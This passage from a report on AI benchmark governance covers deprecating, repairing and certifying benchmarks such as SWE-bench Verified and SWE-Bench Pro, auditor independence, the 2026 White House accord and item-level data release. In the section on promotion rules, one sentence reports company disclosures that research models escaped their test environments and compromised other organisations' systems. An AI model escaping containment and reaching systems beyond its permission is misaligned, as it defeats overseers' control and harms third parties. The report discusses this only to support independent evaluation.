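| Contamination | Models have memorised the items |
| Statistical bias | A model does well by always giving the most common answer |
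| Annotation errors | Reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in MMLU |
| Obsolete task | Unscrambling letters as a test of reasoning |
| Outdated assumptions | Finding one fact in a long text, when real uses require combining several |
| Shifts in meaning | Social conventions change, but the labels stay the same |

Contamination and bias may call for only partial deprecation, in which the maintainers remove or correct the affected items. An obsolete task or an outdated assumption usually calls for full deprecation. The deprecation report should give the reasons and a timetable, name an alternative if there is one, and explain how to interpret past results.

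The researchers set no thresholds and compare their criteria to case law. A single threshold would make little sense, because the acceptable error rate depends on the smallest difference that matters to the user. A benchmark with 6% faulty items can still separate a model scoring 40% from one scoring 80%, but it cannot support a claim based on a one-point lead.

The next audit is easier to schedule in advance. By the earlier calculation, a benchmark with 5% faulty items should get a new audit by the time the top score reaches 80%, when those items could account for a quarter of the best model's failures. The auditors should randomly sample passes as well as failures.

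Recommending a replacement carries its own risk, and the replacement needs the same audit as the benchmark it replaces. San Joaquin and colleagues include a partly fictional report that deprecates most of the original SWE-bench and directs users to Verified. Seven months after they published it, OpenAI abandoned Verified and repeated the mistake by recommending Pro. In July OpenAI named no replacement, which was the better choice.

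### Repair, demotion, restriction or withdrawal

A benchmark in trouble does not always have to disappear. The four responses below suit different problems, though no standard defines them this way.

| Response | When it fits | What the scores can still support |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | People can find the faults and fix them | The old uses, once the new version has passed its own checks |
| Demotion | The evidence no longer supports a demanding use | Less demanding uses, such as looking for weak spots |
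| Restriction to weaker models | The items are sound, but the best models solve nearly all of them | Comparing models below the top |
| Withdrawal | The task no longer matters, or too many answers have leaked | Historical research |

A benchmark can lose its validity even if nobody edits it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Reviewers had checked the benchmark thoroughly before release, but 28 tasks needed repair. Twelve of those had broken after release because software packages or web content had changed.

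The researchers ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. The rankings were much the same, with a correlation of 0.958, but agents moved by up to three places and scores changed by up to 12 points. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

Scale AI's repair of SWE-Bench Pro led directly to a restriction. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. The project repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Whenever an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task using only the new text. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks far exceed OpenAI's count of broken tasks, but 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for instance to stop the scorer from running unrelated tests.

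On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. The new version was saturated at the top from the start, although weaker systems score between 87.2% and 97.5%. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the subset still can't separate the top four systems. The new setup prevents models from looking up the original fixes during the test, but it can't remove the effect of any fixes they saw in training.

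Nadgir and colleagues argue against replacing a benchmark as soon as top scores converge. After they corrected CORE-Bench Hard, the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. But GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one harness and 51.3% with another, so the benchmark could still help a company choose the software around a model. This argument applies to benchmarks with sound items, but not to Verified, where known faults could explain most of the remaining failures. Epoch AI in effect demoted Verified by keeping its scores online under the label "Flawed".

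### What happens to past scores

Past scores should stay on record, labeled with the instrument's version and new status. How to correct them depends on what the maintainers changed. If they only removed items, anyone with the per-item results can recalculate the old score. If they changed the scorer, they can regrade the saved answers. If they changed the instructions or the time limit, the models have to take the test again.

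Recalculating scores without the faulty tasks can change how the models rank. Suppose model A passes 400 of Verified's 500 tasks and model B passes 395, but 35 of A's passes and only 10 of B's are on the 82 faulty tasks. On the other 418 tasks, A scores 87.3% and B scores 92.1%. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks leaderboards to publish a second score on any cleaner subset, together with the audit results. The second score can also be biased. The Verified audit started from o3's failures, so removing the faulty tasks removes many of those failures but few of o3's undeserved passes.

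Everyone also has to use the same subset, but at least three cleaned versions of SWE-Bench Pro now exist. Dan and colleagues kept 642 tasks, and another team revised 102 tasks without removing any. *One to More, More to One* (2026) kept 618. It excluded a task only if there was published evidence against that specific task, and OpenAI's audit added only one exclusion to those from other audits. If an auditor publishes the percentage of faulty items without listing them, others can't correct their scores.

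### Reopening decisions

A decision based on a withdrawn score may still be right. The people responsible for it should work out whether the fault raised or lowered the score, and whether a corrected score could have changed the decision. A buyer should worry most about faults that raise scores, but a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous should worry more about faults that lower them, because they can hide a dangerous ability.

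Suppose a developer tightens its safeguards once a model can fix 85% of problems like those in Verified. One model solved 375 of the 500 tasks, or 75%. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, it solved 375 of the 418 sound ones, or 89.7%, so the developer has to reopen the decision. A model that scored 60% could have solved at most 71.8% of the sound tasks, so the decision about it can stand unless further faults turn up.

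## Who decides on promotion, and under what rules

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation in July. It made both decisions alone, although it sells models that the benchmark ranks. As of early December 2026, no recognised body appears to certify AI benchmarks in tiers. To promote instruments between tiers, a body would need a procedure and people fit to apply it.

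### Seven rules for promotion

The rules below borrow from metrology, medicine and psychological testing. No standards body has adopted them for AI.

| Rule | In practice | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | The builder registers the claim, the limits and the analysis before anyone opens the held-out labels | Someone picks a limit that the results happen to meet |
| A decision-maker without a stake | Nobody who built the benchmark, or whose models it ranks, has a vote | A builder promotes its own product, or a developer promotes a test that flatters its models |
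| Independent reproduction | Outsiders repeat the test and label some responses themselves | Bugs and wrong labels pass for findings |
| Published reasons | The body publishes its verdict on each criterion, with the evidence | Outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from a favour |
| Appeal | A different panel hears objections from builders, developers and users | One panel's mistake stands |
| An expiry date | The status lapses unless the builder renews it | A label outlives its evidence |
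| Reassessment after changes | New items, a new scorer or a new test setup reopen the decision | A new instrument inherits the status of an old one |

Fixing the criteria in advance matters most when a result is borderline. TenantTest, the invented benchmark of legal advice, did not qualify for promotion because the chatbot's true error rate could have been as high as about 5%, above the charity's 2% limit. A builder free to set the limit after seeing the results could have argued for 6% and passed with the same data.

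Builders can also pass by trying repeatedly. Suppose an inadequate LLM judge has a 5% chance of passing on any fresh set of labelled answers. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The body should therefore register every attempt before it begins and publish failures as well as passes.

An outside team that only reruns the builder's code on the builder's labels will reproduce the builder's mistakes. In Gringras's study, a scoring program counted the pronoun "I" as an answer, and anyone who reran it would have got the same wrong figure. The team also has to read the raw outputs, which outsiders often cannot do with unreleased models. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside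 the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

Recent US policy is a counterexample to the rule on published reasons. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). According to the Center for American Progress, the government then drew up a voluntary framework for developers of covered models, which it reportedly finished in early August but declined to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the framework with officials, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

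An agency can reasonably keep test items about hacking secret, because they can help attackers, and still publish its criteria and reasons. Developers also need somewhere to contest a faulty test, since official decisions can do them serious harm. In June, for example, the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned.

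The rule on changes needs a minimum threshold, or builders would face a full review for correcting a typo. One solution is to run the old and new versions on the same saved answers and count the verdicts that differ. If a new judge changes 3 of TenantTest's 600 verdicts, the rate of flagged answers moves by at most half a percentage point. If it changes 30, the rate could move by 5 percentage points, more than twice the charity's limit.

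### Who could decide

| Decision-maker | Who pays | Stake in the result | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's authors | Their employer or a grant | They want people to use the benchmark | All the items, and models on public sale |
| A consortium, such as MLCommons | Its members and backers | Some backers sell models that it tests | Its own private items, and models that developers submit |
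| A government institute | Taxpayers | None in sales, but the government has its own aims | Whatever developers agree to or the law requires |
| An accredited laboratory | Usually the client | It wants the client to come back | Whatever the client supplies |
| The proposed US clearinghouse | Developers, through an opt-in fee | Auditors do not choose their clients | Not settled |

A benchmark's authors know its weaknesses best, so they have to assemble the evidence. Their own word can be enough for an exploratory test, where a mistake does little harm, but not for a status that others will rely on.

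The consortium MLCommons has the most developed plan. It has announced an AILuminate Global Assurance Program, whose backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers could run private benchmarks before release, both for practice while tuning a model and as an official test. The programme would turn the official results into a risk label for non-specialists, and would help build versions of the benchmarks for particular languages, regions and industries. MLCommons presents the programme as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI but sets no metrics for acceptable risk.

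The label would describe models, but MLCommons would still vouch for the benchmarks behind it. It already calls them "proven", and the announcement mentions no outside review of their status. Google and Microsoft also sell models that the programme could rate. This is a reason to give people from outside the consortium the vote on each benchmark, though it is not evidence of bias. MLCommons already invites buyers to use the labels when they assess vendors, although the programme is still mostly a plan.

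A government institute such as NIST doesn't depend on developers' fees. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has begun testing models on blind data. However, its AI centre, CAISI, has only about thirty staff and total funding of only about $30 million since 2024, according to a blog post by stephenvantran (2026) that relies on Federal News Network. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded centre that could recruit as freely as companies do and develop benchmarks without commercial interests. But the centre's methods are also meant to benefit US companies, which would give it a different kind of stake.

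ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment and sound records, manages threats to its impartiality, and estimates the uncertainty of its results. The accreditation covers a listed set of tests but does not grade the tests themselves. A laboratory has to validate any method that is non-standard or that it designed itself, but ISO/IEC 17025 does not set out how to validate a language-model benchmark. Accreditation could show that a laboratory runs SWE-bench Verified correctly, but it would not necessarily have exposed the 82 faulty tasks.

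The other problem is that companies can end up capturing the auditors they pay, a concern that NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, relays in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the independence and science of outside evaluators, while Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them.

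The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect an opt-in fee from industry, and assign an auditor to each audit so that developers could not choose a lenient one. The federation prefers this to direct testing by agencies, partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise.

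The best-known alternative to a clearinghouse relies more on the market. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an advocate's account, describes a system in which government sets safety standards, licensed private organisations compete to verify AI systems, and developers opt in. Competition could lower prices and improve methods, but verifiers would have a reason to be lenient with the companies that choose them. A clearinghouse removes that incentive, although a developer that expects bad results could still stay out of either scheme. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes paying for assessments from a pooled fund under independent management. It also calls for eligibility rules for assessors and the four-eyes principle, under which a second person has to approve each important step.

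The clearinghouse would accredit auditors rather than benchmarks, but it could assign instruments to reviewers in the same way. Dividing the work looks better than relying on any single decision-maker. The authors would submit the evidence, an accredited laboratory would repeat the test, and reviewers whom neither side chose would decide on promotion. A common fund would pay the reviewers' fees.

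### Access and independence

Outside evaluators need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes the evaluators subordinates who cannot risk results that developers dislike. By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Its reason is that some of the worst risks can arise long before a model is ready for release. Apollo is moving into this role itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

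Both concerns matter less when promoting an instrument than when approving a model. To validate a scorer, reviewers need responses from a wide range of models, and they can get many from public services or open-weight models. They need a developer's help only to check that the evidence still holds for that developer's newest system. An embedded evaluator could do that check well but should not vote on the result, because they will have come to depend on the company for daily access.

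*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most work on access has focused on protecting developers' secrets and neglected those of evaluators. A promotion body's secrets would include any private test items.

### What law and voluntary commitments require

Most current rules concern who does the testing. The EU's AI Act also regulates the evaluations themselves. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and document adversarial testing. The act does not specify which benchmarks qualify or how reliable they must be. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It has no tiers or list of approved instruments, so each company has to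 justify the tests it chose.

The United States relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026 and which creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

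Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

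The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) criticises this gap in *Schellman CEO*. Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. The accord leaves the same gap for tests, so a company could meet every deadline with an auditor who relies on a benchmark that nobody has validated.

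The January standards could help. They are to cover controls that keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company needs a test to know whether such a control works, and it could set a minimum level of evidence for that test, though the White House's published dates do not require it to.

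Leading developers have also promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but evidence is still missing, a gap summed up by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A competent, independent auditor with full access can still report a wrong number if the instrument is bad. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want as "notoriously difficult" to construct.

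*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats test suites, thresholds and grading rules as compliance evidence that auditors must be able to inspect. On that view, an audit report under the accord should list every instrument its conclusions rely on, with each instrument's version, its status and the use that status covers.

### Releasing results item by item

Reviewers can check much more if they see how each model did on each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should by default release the items, the test conditions, the models' responses and the score for each response. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

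One check correlates success on an item with success on the rest of the benchmark. For one question in the knowledge test MMLU, the correlation was 0.84, so models that did well overall usually got it right. Other questions had near-zero or negative correlations, which suggests they may be faulty in a way the overall score would hide.

Another check exposed a validity problem in part of bAbI, an older test of simple deduction. A typical item states that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped about 1,000 items by which models answered them correctly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animal a model tends to name.

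Publishing the items makes contamination easier, however. The researchers reply that developers can filter known items out of their training data and that outsiders can investigate suspicious results. That helps only with developers who want to filter. Their better reply is that evaluators can combine release with held-out sets, access for verified researchers, or an embargo. Each option lets different people check different things:

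| What the builder releases | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| A right-or-wrong mark for each numbered item and model | Error bars, paired comparisons, items that strong models miss | The answer key and the scorer's verdicts |
| Everything, to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement | The reviewers can check all of it | Everyone else has to trust the reviewers |
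| Everything, once the items retire | Anyone can check all of it | The items now in use |

Even the first option can leak answers. If a vendor keeps its model's answers to multiple-choice questions, it learns the correct answer whenever it can match a "right" to a question. Builders can make matching harder by shuffling the item numbers before release.

A promotion needs the second option, because the reviewers have to see live items before they decide. The third lets others check the decision afterwards. A builder with 1,000 secret items could publish 200 each year and write 200 new ones. The other 800 would link the old form to the new. A benchmark that models are quickly mastering would need its items replaced faster.

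Every test run already produces the responses, so evaluators only have to convert, check and upload them. Maintaining a shared archive takes more work and is ongoing, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Objections to certification

Publishing a threshold encourages people to meet the number and ignore its purpose. For example, a builder can reach a required kappa just by choosing a sample with more unsafe responses. Outside assessment can also become an empty formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change what employers do.

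A promotion body can address this by fixing the sampling rule along with the threshold and requiring builders to state which uses and harms the test leaves out. Abolishing thresholds would not solve the problem, because reviewers would then have even more room to approve what they like. Reviewers should also be able to refuse an instrument that meets every threshold, provided they publish the reason and the builder can appeal.

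Once buyers ask for a certification label, developers will tune their models to earn it, and the practice tests in MLCommons's programme would help them do so. Some of this tuning will make models safer, for example by teaching them to refuse bomb-making requests of every kind. But a model may learn to handle only the kinds of prompt in the benchmark.

Comparing a model's results on practice prompts and secret ones can reveal some of its tuning to the benchmark. AILuminate has 12,000 of each. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 0.5% of the practice prompts and 1.0% of the secret ones. If the prompts are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two sets are equally hard, the model has probably learned something specific to the practice set. The comparison misses any tuning to a style that both sets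 share, so reviewers also need new kinds of attack that neither set contains.

Speed is a harder problem. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a six-month review could begin with a useful test and end with a nearly saturated one. Methods may also go out of date, and a slow body could certify ones designed for chatbots. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, drawing on a Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University workshop, that many existing practices suit agents poorly.

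Reviewers can save time by promoting the parts of an instrument that change slowly, such as the definition of the construct, the rules for writing items and the method for checking the scorer. Each new batch of items then needs only a short check. According to Desai, AIUC-1, a commercial scheme for AI agents, already includes quarterly retesting. Legal scholars Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law already provides the authority for continuing evaluation of AI systems.

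Waiting for certified evidence can do harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect some risks, and notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* (Manheim) argues that imperfect evaluations are far better than policy without any evidence.

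A promotion system can take account of both arguments by requiring more evidence to remove safeguards than to add them. If a provisional test suggests that a model can help with a cyberattack, a regulator can reasonably ask for safeguards while someone checks the test. A low score on that test should not be enough to remove safeguards. False alarms under this rule waste time and money, so the extra safeguards should end on a fixed date unless better evidence supports them.

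Cost may limit who takes part. Having two lawyers label TenantTest's 400 held-out answers would cost $24,000 at $30 per answer per lawyer, not including any outside rerun. That would be a small expense for a large developer but not for a charity. Desai also warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market.

The cost is easier to share than the cost of auditing a company, because the status belongs to the instrument. Ten charities that want to use TenantTest for the same decision in the same setup could pay $2,400 each, as long as the judge is about equally accurate on all of their chatbots. Sharing would not help with tests that only one small group needs. Large developers could also pay to promote the benchmarks on which their models score well, while those on which they score poorly stay provisional for lack of money. The people running a common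 fund would therefore need a say in which instruments come up for review, with buyers and affected users helping to choose them.
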